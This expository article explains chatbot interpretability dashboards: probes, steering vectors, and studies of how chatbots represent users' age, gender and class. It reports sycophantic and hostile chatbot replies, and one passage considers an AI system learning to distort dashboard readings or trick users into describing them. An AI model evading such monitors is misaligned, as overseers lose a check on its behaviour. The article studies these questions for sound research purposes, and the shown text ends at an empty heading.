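# Showing users a chatbot's model of itself and its model of them

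## How a chatbot's internal state can be read and changed

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. To reply to a message, the network computes millions of numbers that the user never sees. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They can now read some of them, such as those that represent whether the user is a child or whether the chatbot is flattering the user, and alter them to change the reply. Since 2023, some of these researchers have argued that users should see such readings too, on a dashboard beside the chat.

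### From a typed message to a reply

Before a language model processes a conversation, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download and gives the size of their vocabulary as 201,088 tokens. Besides what the person typed, the sequence of tokens includes the operator's instructions and special markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it.

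The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information between positions, so that the list for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence, and then transforms each list separately. It adds the results to the lists it received. The numbers at each layer are called the network's activations. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

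The larger of the two OpenAI models has 36 layers and 2,880 numbers per list. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more recent Chinese model whose Pro version has 61 layers and 7,168 numbers per list. At one list per layer, that is more than 430,000 activations per token, or over 43 million for a 100-token message.

A chatbot's activations don't reach the chat window, which carries only text. OpenAI's format sorts the model's output into separate channels for written reasoning, calls to other software and the answer that users see, but all three contain tokens rather than activations. The activations stay on the company's machines, and a user who obtained them would see only unlabelled decimals. To build the display of a chatbot's internal state described in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn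 (2026) had to run a downloadable model themselves, because their method needs the activations while the model is working. Academic research of this kind depends on such open-weight models, mostly small ones.

### Concepts as directions

Two numbers locate a point on a map, and three locate a point in a room. A list of 5,120 numbers, the size used in Meta's older chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B, locates a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but lengths, angles and directions in it are calculated the same way. When researchers say that a concept is a direction in activation space, they mean that activations tend to lie further along that direction the more strongly the concept is present.

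The idea is older than chatbots. Earlier language software gave every word one fixed list of numbers. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites the well-known finding that subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" is therefore roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen".

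It is unclear how far this holds in modern models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak claim, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all of them are. A dashboard needs only the weak claim, and only for the attributes it displays. However, a 5,120-dimensional space has at most 5,120 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. The usual explanation for how it does this, known as superposition, is that the directions overlap.

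### Reading and steering, with an example

A probe is a small classifier that reads one attribute from the activations. The common logistic kind computes

p = σ(x·θ)

where x is the activation and θ a list of weights of the same length. The dot is an instruction to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then squeezes that sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training a probe means finding the weights that best separate, say, conversations with children from conversations with adults; the language model itself does not change. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained a separate probe for each category of user, such as adolescents or older adults, against all the other categories of the same attribute. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation,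 "I think the age of this user is", and read the activation at its last token.

A projection score needs no classifier, only a direction v, which researchers usually obtain by comparing average activations with and without a trait. For an activation a, the score is

s = a·v/|v|²

where |v| is the length of v. The result is how far a reaches along v, counted in multiples of v. Karny and colleagues take a from the last token of the user's message. That is the point just before the reply begins, so the display can update before the chatbot has produced a word.

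Steering replaces the activation x with

x + Nv

where N sets the strength. The later layers then carry on from the altered numbers. Chen and colleagues used N = 8 in layers 20 to 29 and repeated the addition for each new token until the reply was complete.

Now suppose a network had only three numbers per token, and that its activation after the user's message is x = (1, 2, 2). The attribute of interest is whether the user is an expert, and a trained probe has the weights θ = (0.5, −1, 0.5). Then

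x·θ = 1×0.5 + 2×(−1) + 2×0.5 = −0.5, so p = σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38

and a dashboard would show 38 per cent. Let the direction for expertise be v = (2, 0, 1), whose squared length is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. The projection score is

s = (1×2 + 2×0 + 2×1)/5 = 0.8

Steering with N = 1 gives x + v = (3, 2, 3). The probe's sum is now 1.5 − 2 + 1.5 = 1, so p rises to about 0.73, and the projection score becomes 9/5 = 1.8. Each added v raises the score by exactly one, because the score is divided by |v|². The probability rises by less each time, to 0.92 at N = 2 and 0.98 at N = 3, because σ flattens out towards 1. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports a similar S-shaped curve for behaviour, in which the effect of steering grows almost in a straight line at low strengths and then tapers off.

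### Readable is not the same as used

Suppose the later layers of this small network depend only on the second number. Steering along v leaves that number at 2, so the reading would rise from 38 to 73 per cent but the reply would not change. An attribute can therefore be readable from a model's activations even if the model does not use it.

A real model can encode information about a user that has no effect on its replies. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) studied requests for emails and job applications. A small Llama model encoded the gender of a sign-off name in much the same places as gendered writing habits, such as hedging. The writing habits had large and consistent effects on the replies, but the names had none.

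In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in one of Google's Gemma models. They split the activations into thousands of simpler features, then ranked these features by how heavily the probe weighted them and, separately, by how strongly the model's True or False answer depended on them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing shared features flipped the answer for up to 27 per cent of statements, against 6 per cent for features on the probe's list alone and 1 per cent for random ones. The study covers one probe on one narrow task. Probes can still be useful, since the shared features clearly affected the answers, but those features could not have been identified from the probe's accuracy alone.

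In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six sizes of an older research model at eight stages of training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest stage. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than a random push. It had the opposite of the intended effect in four combinations and the intended effect in one. Xun used the simplest possible push, at a single layer, so stronger methods may well do better. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in an image model, where swapping some activations changed the model's answers even though probes could recover little from them. A probe's failure to find an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the attribute has no effect on a model's answers.

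A high probe score can also be misleading because the input text alone may predict the answer. If a user mentions her grandchildren, a program that only counts words could estimate her age, and a probe that does the same reveals little about the network. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes first measuring what simple features of the input already predict, then crediting the probe only with what it adds. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies this way, including one on user demographics. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

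Observation alone cannot show whether a model uses what a probe reads. The mention of grandchildren affects both the activations and the reply, so the two will be correlated across recorded conversations whether the reply depends on an internal estimate of age or only on the word "grandchildren". To find out which, a researcher has to keep the conversation fixed, add or subtract the age direction in the activations, and see whether the reply changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an earlier test of this sort, in which Elazar and colleagues removed the direction a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed. A random direction of the same length is a useful control, since almost any large enough disturbance will alter the output.

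Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes, one for reading the user's attributes from the chatbot's internal state and another for controlling how the chatbot represents them. They did this because the direction that reads an attribute best may not be the one that changes the chatbot's behaviour most.

### What else a steering vector changes

Even when an intervention succeeds, a steering vector can change more than the attribute it is named for. Suppose the three-number network has a second probe, with weights (1, −1, 0), that estimates whether the user is formal. Before steering, the probe's sum is 1 − 2 = −1, which gives a 27 per cent probability that the user is formal. After one step along the expertise direction, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the probability is 73 per cent. The step was meant to change only expertise, but the two directions overlap, so moving the activation along one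 also moves it along the other.

The problem can come from the examples used to compute the vector as well as from overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a vector computed from a limited set of examples may also pick up whatever else varied with the target. If the experts in the examples also wrote longer messages, the "expertise" vector will partly represent message length.

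Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how often steering a model towards one behaviour changes others. They steered three open-weight models towards one behaviour at a time, from a list of 67, and had another model score the replies on all 67. Each steered behaviour shifted roughly 22 to 33 others. The typical shift was modest, 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. Much of the pattern in the side effects followed a single dimension, from elaborate answers to terse ones. The effects were not always mutual. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

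Better steering methods still have side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including plain written instructions, on two Gemma models. No activation steering method brought out the target concept more strongly than the best written instructions without also causing more side effects, and these generally grew with the strength of the steering. A dashboard slider marked "expertise" will therefore probably change other things as well. In research, a changed reply shows that the vector had an effect, but it doesn't prove that the attribute named on the vector's label was responsible.

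### The user model and the system model

Two kinds of internal representation matter most for the dashboards proposed so far. The user model represents characteristics of the person talking with the language model, such as age, expertise, mood or intent. The system model represents the language model's own overall behaviour, such as whether it is writing fiction, flattering the user or being hostile. The term "system model" does not imply consciousness.

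Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing, and so does a chatbot writing in Portuguese. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) describe a conversation in which ChatGPT addressed a woman in the masculine, even when she asked for help choosing clothes for a formal event. It switched to the feminine when she mentioned that she was thinking of wearing a dress. They acknowledged that the statistics of the training text could produce such a switch without any model of the user. They guessed that ChatGPT does represent the user's gender, even in English, where "you" doesn't indicate gender, but they had not looked inside the network to check.

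## The argument for showing the system model and the user model

The guess about gender was a small part of a larger proposal. In the same 2023 essay, Viégas and Wattenberg argued that chatbots should have instruments, as cars and ovens do, and that these should show the system model and the user model. They called the argument "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a system model or a user model in any large system. With its steps numbered, the argument runs as follows:

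1. Neural networks contain interpretable models of the world they deal with, or at least partial ones.
2. Simplified readings of these models would help people use the networks, so the models are natural targets for interface design.
3. Two of them, the system model and the user model, matter in almost every application, because every interface has a system and a user.
4. Therefore, a chatbot should have a display beside the conversation that shows the current state of both.

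Viégas and Wattenberg added the reason in the third step when they revised the essay as *Dashboards for AI* (2025) for The Bridge, a magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering. They wrote that "you can't have an interface without a system and a user". In 2023 they had said only that the two models seemed likely to play a role in most sufficiently complicated systems.

### Do networks contain models of the world?

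The first step is a version of what Viégas and Wattenberg call the world model hypothesis, which is that the important aspects of a network's behaviour depend on interpretable models of things in its world. Their main evidence was that researchers who look for interpretable representations often find them. In image networks, for example, some individual neurons respond to curves, lamps or floppy ears.

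In the best-known case, a 2022 study, Viégas, Wattenberg and their colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network was never given the rules or shown a board, yet probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to flip a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the original probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board positions themselves. A later team succeeded with linear probes, but only after labelling the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A network's model of its world may therefore use different variables from the ones a dashboard designer would choose.

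The opposing view is that language models learn only statistical patterns. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues described them as "stochastic parrots", which string together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. On this view, the word "dress" alone switched ChatGPT to the feminine, and there is no underlying model to display. Viégas and Wattenberg called this view plausible but considered the question open.

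Some later experiments support the sceptics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, and it was accurate even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of gravitational force. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have generalised well from these examples. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the slice of data. In Othello, the networks they tested relied more on which moves were legal next than on the board itself. An ordinary probe could miss this, because both may be readable from the same activations.

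*Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes two senses of "world model". In the weak sense, the state of the world can be read from the network's activations. In the strong sense, the network also has a single coherent model, which it uses and can apply to new situations. Most of the evidence supports only the weak sense. Whether a network has a coherent model seems to depend largely on its training data. An Othello network trained on random games, which reach a wide range of positions, passed tests of coherence that a network trained on championship games failed. The text that chatbots learn from is more like the championship games, since people write mainly about what they find worth describing.

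Viégas and Wattenberg had allowed for this in 2023 with a weaker hypothesis. They wrote that the rest of their argument might need only some world models, or some functions of the activations, that have a general effect on the network's behaviour. A typical network may well combine these with many memorised statistics that nobody can interpret.

This is a good reply to the claim that there are only statistics. A dashboard doesn't need a theory of the whole network, only a handful of quantities that influence the reply. If an association between dresses and femininity leads a chatbot to treat someone as a woman for the rest of a conversation, she may want to know, whether or not the association deserves to be called a model. The orbit experiment is more troubling. If a chatbot's picture of its user is as piecemeal as that network's physics, it might treat the same person as 30 when recommending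 clothes and as 60 when discussing medication, and a single "age" dial would be wrong in one of those cases. The weaker hypothesis also gives designers more work, because they have to show separately that each reading affects the replies.

### Instruments, transcripts and the limits of text

The second step relies mostly on analogy. Cars have fuel gauges, ovens have thermometers and coffeemakers have blinking lights, because people use machines more safely when they know something about their internal state. The essay's closest parallel is a Tesla's touchscreen, which shows the lanes, cars and pedestrians the software has detected and so helps drivers judge how far to trust it. Tesla's engineers built that model of the road deliberately, whereas a chatbot's models would have formed during training. Viégas and Wattenberg expected this difference to stop mattering once researchers could read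 the learned models too.

Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* describes a talk in which Viégas added a historical example from the National Railway Museum in York. The earliest steam locomotives had controls for moving and stopping but no way to measure things like water consumption, and some exploded. Railways later built dynamometer cars, which were carriages full of measuring equipment, and safety improved.

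However, railway staff used the dynamometer cars, not passengers, so the example supports having instruments better than it supports giving them to everyone. In *AI Dashboard Design*, a talk from December 2024, Viégas made the broader claim that interpretability can make neural networks safer and more effective only if both lay users and experts have access to it, but that claim needs separate evidence.

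The Tesla analogy fits the user model better than the system model. A driver can check the screen by looking through the windscreen, and a chatbot's user can check the user model against what she knows about herself, such as her age and how much chemistry she has studied. She can't check the system model this way. If a dial indicates that the chatbot is being sincere, she can compare it only with the reply she was already unsure about.

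The essay's other main example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had recently had some widely reported hostile conversations. In one, it wrote "You have not been a good user" and, shortly afterwards, "I have been a good Bing". Viégas and Wattenberg conjectured that the first sentence reflected a judgement in the chatbot's user model and that the second pointed to a system model. They proposed a special warning for negative judgements of the user, like a car's low-fuel light. In this conversation, though, the user could already see the hostility in the text. A warning would have helped only if it had appeared before the chatbot turned hostile, and we can't tell from a transcript whether it would have.

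The case for a display is stronger for sycophancy, because sycophancy is harder to spot in the text. Harvard Magazine describes a test in which researchers asked a chatbot whether it would prefer a smaller government with fewer services or a bigger one with more. It chose the smaller government after they introduced themselves as a conservative man, and the bigger one after they introduced themselves as a liberal woman. Either answer alone looks like an ordinary opinion. Users would have to compare the two conversations to see the pattern, and they normally see only one.

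A dashboard might show users things they couldn't learn by asking the chatbot. Viégas and Wattenberg answered the objection that language can express anything by saying that people also rely on faces and gestures when they talk to one another, and that there may be information about its internals that an AI system "cannot or will not express". *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues, more technically, that a language model's world model is in its activations and the tokens are only the interface. Chatbots' descriptions of themselves can also be unreliable. But a dashboard has to translate the activations too, and the probes it uses make errors of their own.

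Viégas and Wattenberg didn't expect the readings to be steady. When a Tesla stops at a traffic light, the cars on its screen sometimes flicker and jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the software's picture of the road is imperfect. Similarly, a reading that wavered between "adult" and "child" could prompt the user to clear up the confusion. This works only if the chatbot's model of the user is what wavers. A poor probe would give wavering readings even if that model were stable, and the user couldn't tell the difference. The designers would have to rule this out first, for example by checking whether the chatbot's replies change when the reading does.

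Finally, they thought a display could help if a system ever tried to harm people, because the human would have information about the system's internal state that the system might not be able to use. They acknowledged that the system might learn to distort the readings or trick the user into describing them, and suggested a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions. That norm offers little protection from an AI agent that can see the user's screen.

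### What to show, and how to show it

A large network may represent far more than fits on a screen, so Viégas and Wattenberg considered choosing which features to show the most important design decision, and they thought only extensive experiments could settle it. Some readings could be useful but still undesirable. The user's presumed gender matters for advice about clothes, but automated guesses about gender cause many problems. A programming assistant might accurately estimate a developer's skill, which some developers would find reassuring and others insulting. As a possible test for features of the user model, Viégas and Wattenberg suggested three questions from a saying about what to ask before speaking: "Is it true? Is it necessary? Is it kind?"

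The first question could mean "Is the user really a beginner?" or "Does the chatbot really represent the user as a beginner?" Only the latter makes sense here, because a designer who asked the former would hide every mistaken estimate, and those are the ones users most need to see. In the essay's example, a 53-year-old in London would want to know if she was getting fashion advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland. The third question can also conflict with the second. Showing a developer a low but accurate estimate of their skill is unkind, but if the chatbot is simplifying its answers because of that estimate, hiding it leaves the developer without an explanation.

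A feature that is usually unimportant may become worth showing when it suddenly changes. In a mock-up of the dashboard, Viégas and Wattenberg used an orange highlight to mark a switch from factual information to something closer to fiction. In her talk, Viégas compared this to a warning sign in a car: "I just flipped from fact to fiction."

Viégas and Wattenberg recommended showing the readings with plain lights, dials and gauges. A cartoon face that showed the chatbot's "mood" would suggest much more about its inner life than a reading could justify, and a drawing of the user would include details nobody intended. An ordinary gauge would also remind people that they were dealing with a machine. They left open the dispute over whether to describe the chatbot in human terms, because talking with a chatbot is so much like talking with a person that avoiding all such terms might be confusing.

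*People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here's why*, an article from Bing Chat's early days, took a firmer position on human-like design. It criticised Microsoft for releasing a search tool that professed goals and desires, because these had no use in a search engine. But it said that removing human-like behaviour from companion chatbots was "not the answer".

Experiments suggest that the effects of human-like design vary between countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the second study, some people talked to a chatbot with a human icon, a name, an informal style and a warm manner, and others talked to a plainer version. People rated the human-like version as more human on average, but a design that increased trust in one country could reduce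 it in another. These results weaken the assumption that a human-like display always makes people trust a chatbot too much, but they don't remove the objection that a face implies things no probe has measured.

The first of the two studies also suggests that plain gauges may achieve less than Viégas and Wattenberg hoped. When people explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not, about a third mentioned the flow of the conversation and more than a fifth its speed. Hardly anyone mentioned consciousness. A gauge beside the chat leaves the conversation as fluent as before. The labels on the gauges could even add to the problem. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* that reporting what a model "believes" or "wants" invites users to see intentions in statistical structure. They recommend describing internal states in computational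 terms, though they note that nobody has yet established whether this helps.

Finally, Viégas and Wattenberg suggested that the companies that run chatbots send developers data on the model's internal state as well as text. Developers build their own products on a company's model by exchanging text with it through a programming interface, and text is easy to pass on to a website, a messaging service or a voice assistant. The companies could send the extra data in a separate stream or as markup within the text, and each developer could decide how to display it. Without something like this, outsiders can build dashboards only for open-weight models.

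### What the 2025 version added

By 2025, Viégas and Wattenberg had more work to cite. In The Bridge, they pointed to displays from the start-up Goodfire and the non-profit organisation Transluce, and to TalkTuner, a prototype dashboard from their own laboratory. They noted that many of the representations researchers had found were causal, meaning that changing them changed the output predictably. They cut the passages on faces, flickering readings and programming interfaces, and the statement that the argument was untested, but still called the question of which readings would help users "wide open".

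The most important addition was control. In the early 20th century, the altimeter and the artificial horizon, which shows a pilot whether the aircraft is level, made aircraft safer and easier to control. Viégas and Wattenberg expected dashboards to lead to control in the same way, and thought adjustable ones might be especially important for children and other vulnerable users. Control requires more of the technology than monitoring does, because a reading can be useful if it only predicts the reply, but a slider has to change the reply, preferably without changing much else.

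They also suggested that if AI systems had dashboards, a society could discuss what limits to set for them, much as speed limits and speedometers depend on each other. But a speed limit works because 50 kilometres per hour means the same in every car. Researchers compute the vector behind a projection score separately for each model, so a flattery score of 0.8 may correspond to mild politeness in one chatbot and blatant flattery in another. Before regulators could set a limit, someone would have to relate each chatbot's scores to a common measure of its behaviour.

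Viégas and Wattenberg also gave more space to models of particular subjects, a third addition reflected in the new subtitle, *Models of the User, System, and World*. A musician composing with an AI system, for example, might want to see which genre it was working in or how far the melody was modulating. They had already said in 2023 that such models could matter to users, but the longer discussion makes the focus on the system and the user look more like a choice that depends on the application.

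### Are these the two readings most worth showing?

The third step of the argument moves from "always present" to "especially important", but the reason given supports only "always present". Every car has a driver, but its main dials show speed and fuel, not an estimate of the driver's age or temperament. The Tesla screen, the essay's main example of a useful display, mostly shows the road, which is part of neither the system nor the user. Showing that the two models deserve the limited space beside a chat would require comparing them with other things that could go there.

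A chatbot's confidence is an obvious thing to show users. According to Huang and colleagues, research generally finds that lay users prefer signals of confidence and context to an understanding of the model's internals. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI. Of these, 79 per cent considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42 per cent for role-play and entertainment. The survey had no questions about the user model, so it can't show whether people would rather see that or the system model.

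Users may also want a signal without benefiting from it. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, most with some indication of confidence or sources. People who saw a high-confidence signal rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for a low-confidence signal. The type of indicator had small effects on trust, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The researchers paired both high- and low-confidence signals with right and wrong answers, so this measured how people respond to such signals, not how much an accurate one would help. In interviews with eight users, some took a confidence percentage to mean the probability that the answer was right, and others took it to mean how much of the answer was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked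 its work. A dial reading "sycophancy: 40 per cent" would be at least as easy to misunderstand.

Confidence overlaps with the system model. When Viégas and Wattenberg introduced the system model in 2023, they cited evidence that some language models "know what they know", so a measure of confidence taken from the activations would count as part of it. The choice is therefore which individual features to show on the dashboard. Hostility, fictionality and confidence are all candidates, and the argument from universality gives no reason to prefer one to another.

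Sources are a more independent alternative, because they direct the user to something outside the network and require no access to its activations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a chatbot's help. Adding an explanation made them rely more on the chatbot's answers, right or wrong. Adding clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which is what a good display should do. However, checking sources takes effort, and some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed links to pages that did not exist. Sources also don't show what the chatbot has assumed about the user, which the user model could. An answer about pensions may have a sound reference for every sentence and still be wrong for a reader who is 64 and retired, because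 the chatbot has assumed that she is 30 and employed.

The best choice will probably differ between applications. Someone asking for medical advice may need sources, a confidence reading and the age the chatbot has assumed, while a programmer may care more about which version of a language the chatbot is assuming. Researchers have barely begun to compare these choices. Of the eleven existing interfaces that Huang and colleagues list, only three are for lay users. TalkTuner displays information about the user, and the other two display aspects of the chatbot's behaviour. The fourth step of the argument recommends displaying both models, which none of the three does.

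### How much the system model covers

In 2023 Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately defined the system model loosely, to include "any feature that relates to macroscopic aspects of the system's behavior". Taken literally, this covers almost everything. If researchers find a direction in activation space that makes replies longer, it belongs to the system model, because length is a large-scale aspect of behaviour. So do any directions for politeness or for writing in French. It is hard to imagine a finding that would show a chatbot to have no system model in this sense, because researchers who found no such features could always suppose that they had looked in the wrong place.

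The definition also includes features that affect behaviour without representing it. A car's throttle affects its speed, but the throttle's position doesn't measure speed. Similarly, a direction that makes a chatbot hostile need not represent the chatbot as hostile.

This objection applies less to the user model, because it represents a person outside the network whose age or profession a researcher can find out. But the border between the two models is unclear. Viégas and Wattenberg discussed sycophancy under the user model, presumably because flattering people requires some idea of what they want to hear, but sycophancy is also an aspect of the chatbot's overall behaviour.

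A footnote in the 2025 version makes a narrower claim, describing the system model as "an internal model of its own likely behavior". That could turn out to be false, since a chatbot might become hostile without having represented beforehand that its reply would be hostile. A dashboard may not need even this narrower claim to be true. Its users mainly want to know whether a reading predicts the reply, and a feature that causes flattery could predict flattery as well as one that represents it. For each dial, the designer therefore needs a specific claim that an experiment could show to be wrong, for example that a reading taken before the reply begins predicts flattery better than the text of the conversation does.

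## Laboratory evidence that chatbots model their users

A year after Viégas and Wattenberg's essay, their laboratory reported that it could read a chatbot's assumptions about its user from the chatbot's activations, and change its answers by altering those activations. Other teams have since done much the same with newer models and stricter controls. Their experiments mostly show that these internal states affect the replies. It is less certain what the states represent, because a probe that seems to detect that the user is a woman may only be detecting that the conversation is about dresses.

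### The first probes for a user model

To get conversations whose users had known characteristics, Chen and colleagues had language models write 13,900 conversations while playing users of a particular age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They fed the conversations to LLaMa2Chat-13B and trained probes on its activations to predict these attributes. On conversations not used in training, accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the attribute.

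To test whether the chatbot used these attributes, the researchers changed each one in its internal state while it answered 30 questions per attribute. The replies changed in the intended way for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions. When the researchers lowered the chatbot's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status, it no longer mentioned direct flights in its answer to a question about travelling to Hawaii. A user whom the chatbot assumed to be poor would not have known that direct flights had been left out.

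Chen and colleagues trained one set of probes to read the user's attributes and another, the control probes, to steer the replies. The reading probes used activations from the end of the added sentence about the user, where the network is about to name an attribute such as age. In an ordinary conversation, the network is instead preparing a reply. If the user has just asked about flights, any information about her income is mixed with everything else the answer needs. The researchers therefore trained the control probes on the last token of the user's message, which is closer to the state that steering has to change. The control probes were worse than the reading probes at reading the attributes but better at changing the replies.

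*What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues the next year, found directions for the same four attributes in several open-weight chatbots. The researchers added a causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cue's effect on the reply passes through a particular part of the network. It suggested that the user model helps determine the reply, but they called the analysis delicate because the cues are subtle and other differences between conversations can have similar effects.

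### Real users and caricatures

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) pointed out a weakness in the 2024 data. A language model asked to write as an older woman conveys her age and gender mostly through stereotypes. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise stereotypes, and nobody could separate the effect of the stereotypes from that of the attributes.

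Garg later measured how much the caricatures gave away. A classifier that used only the wording of the conversations, and none of the chatbot's activations, predicted the same attributes with scores of 0.91 to 0.98, almost as well as the probes. Garg expresses what a probe adds as a share of the remaining room for improvement, or headroom:

share = (probe − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

Here the floor is the score from the wording alone, and the ceiling is the score of the best possible prediction from the whole input. If the floor is 0.95, the ceiling is 1 and the probe scores 0.97, the share is 0.02/0.05, or 40 per cent. When the floor and ceiling are this close, a small error in the floor changes the share a lot. With a floor of 0.96, the share would be 25 per cent.

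A chatbot learns about a new user only from text, so anything it represents correctly must be predictable from that text somehow. It can therefore have a user model even when the floor is high. But the high floor makes the accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98 weak evidence either way, so the case for a user model in the 2024 work rests on the steering.

To control which stereotypes appeared, Neplenbroek and colleagues assembled 14,000 conversations from templates. The user begins either with a neutral greeting or by stating an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. The user then makes six rounds of requests for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some items are neutral, such as bread, and others are stereotypes, such as beer for men or going to the mall for teenagers. In some conversations, the stereotypes belong to a different group from the one the user named.

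They trained their probes only on the greetings and introductions, with an extra category for "no information", so the training data included no hobbies. They then applied the probes to the full conversations in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. When users said nothing about themselves but mentioned items stereotypically associated with a group, all three models' internal states shifted towards that group, particularly for gender and race.

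For several groups, the stereotypes outweighed even what users had said about themselves. This happened with gender in all three models. In one conversation with Google's Gemma 2, a user introduced himself as a man and asked about clothing design and similar hobbies, and the model ended up treating him as a woman.

In the conversations about neutral items, which provide a baseline for forgetting, the probe for Llama 3.1 still identified the user's stated group more than 90 per cent of the time after six rounds, but for OLMo 2 the figure for age fell to 67 per cent. Some of the apparent stereotyping in OLMo 2 could therefore result from forgetting the user's introduction. The researchers could counteract the stereotypes by steering the models towards the stated identity.

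In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) also trained probes on explicit statements and tested them on hints. They used four open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. In the 2,500 training prompts, users stated their gender, race and class and mentioned someone with different characteristics, such as a poor woman's rich neighbour. To do well, a probe had to distinguish the user from other people in the text.

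The probes transferred well to names. Given one user with a typically female first name and another with a typically male one, the probe for the French model Magistral would correctly tell which was which about 99 per cent of the time. When users mentioned only an occupation, the gender readings in the three larger models closely followed the share of US workers in that occupation who are women, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. The class readings followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

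These associations probably come from the training text. OLMo's training data are public, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted the share of women in them for each occupation. That share correlated at 0.80 with the model's gender readings. The user model therefore seems to start as roughly a population average. An average is a reasonable guess about a stranger, but a dashboard based on it would tend to show a male nurse that the chatbot assumes he is a woman. If the chatbot does assume this, the dashboard is working correctly, and he can correct the assumption.

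Real conversations contain fewer such hints. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on stated attributes also work on ordinary chats. They trained one set of probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user, and another on what they called natural conversations, taken from WildChat (real chats) and WildJailbreak (adversarial prompts). For the natural conversations, they counted as correct whatever answer the model chose when asked about the user. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages over all categories and counts both misses and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

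| Probes trained on | Tested on | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | Explicit cues | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Explicit cues | Natural conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Natural conversations | Explicit cues | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Natural conversations | Natural conversations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The drop from almost perfect to about 0.4 is a serious problem for any dashboard tested only on invented users. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because one set records what the prompt said and the other records what the model guessed. But the second row is the one that matters for a product, since most people don't state their income at the start of a chat.

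A poor probe score doesn't show that the chatbot has no user model, either. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a linear probe's performance depends on the shape of the representation, the number of examples and the fraction of inputs that contain evidence about the attribute. In real chats that fraction can be small, so a probe may be too weak to detect a user model even if the chatbot has one.

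### Measuring what the chatbot assumes

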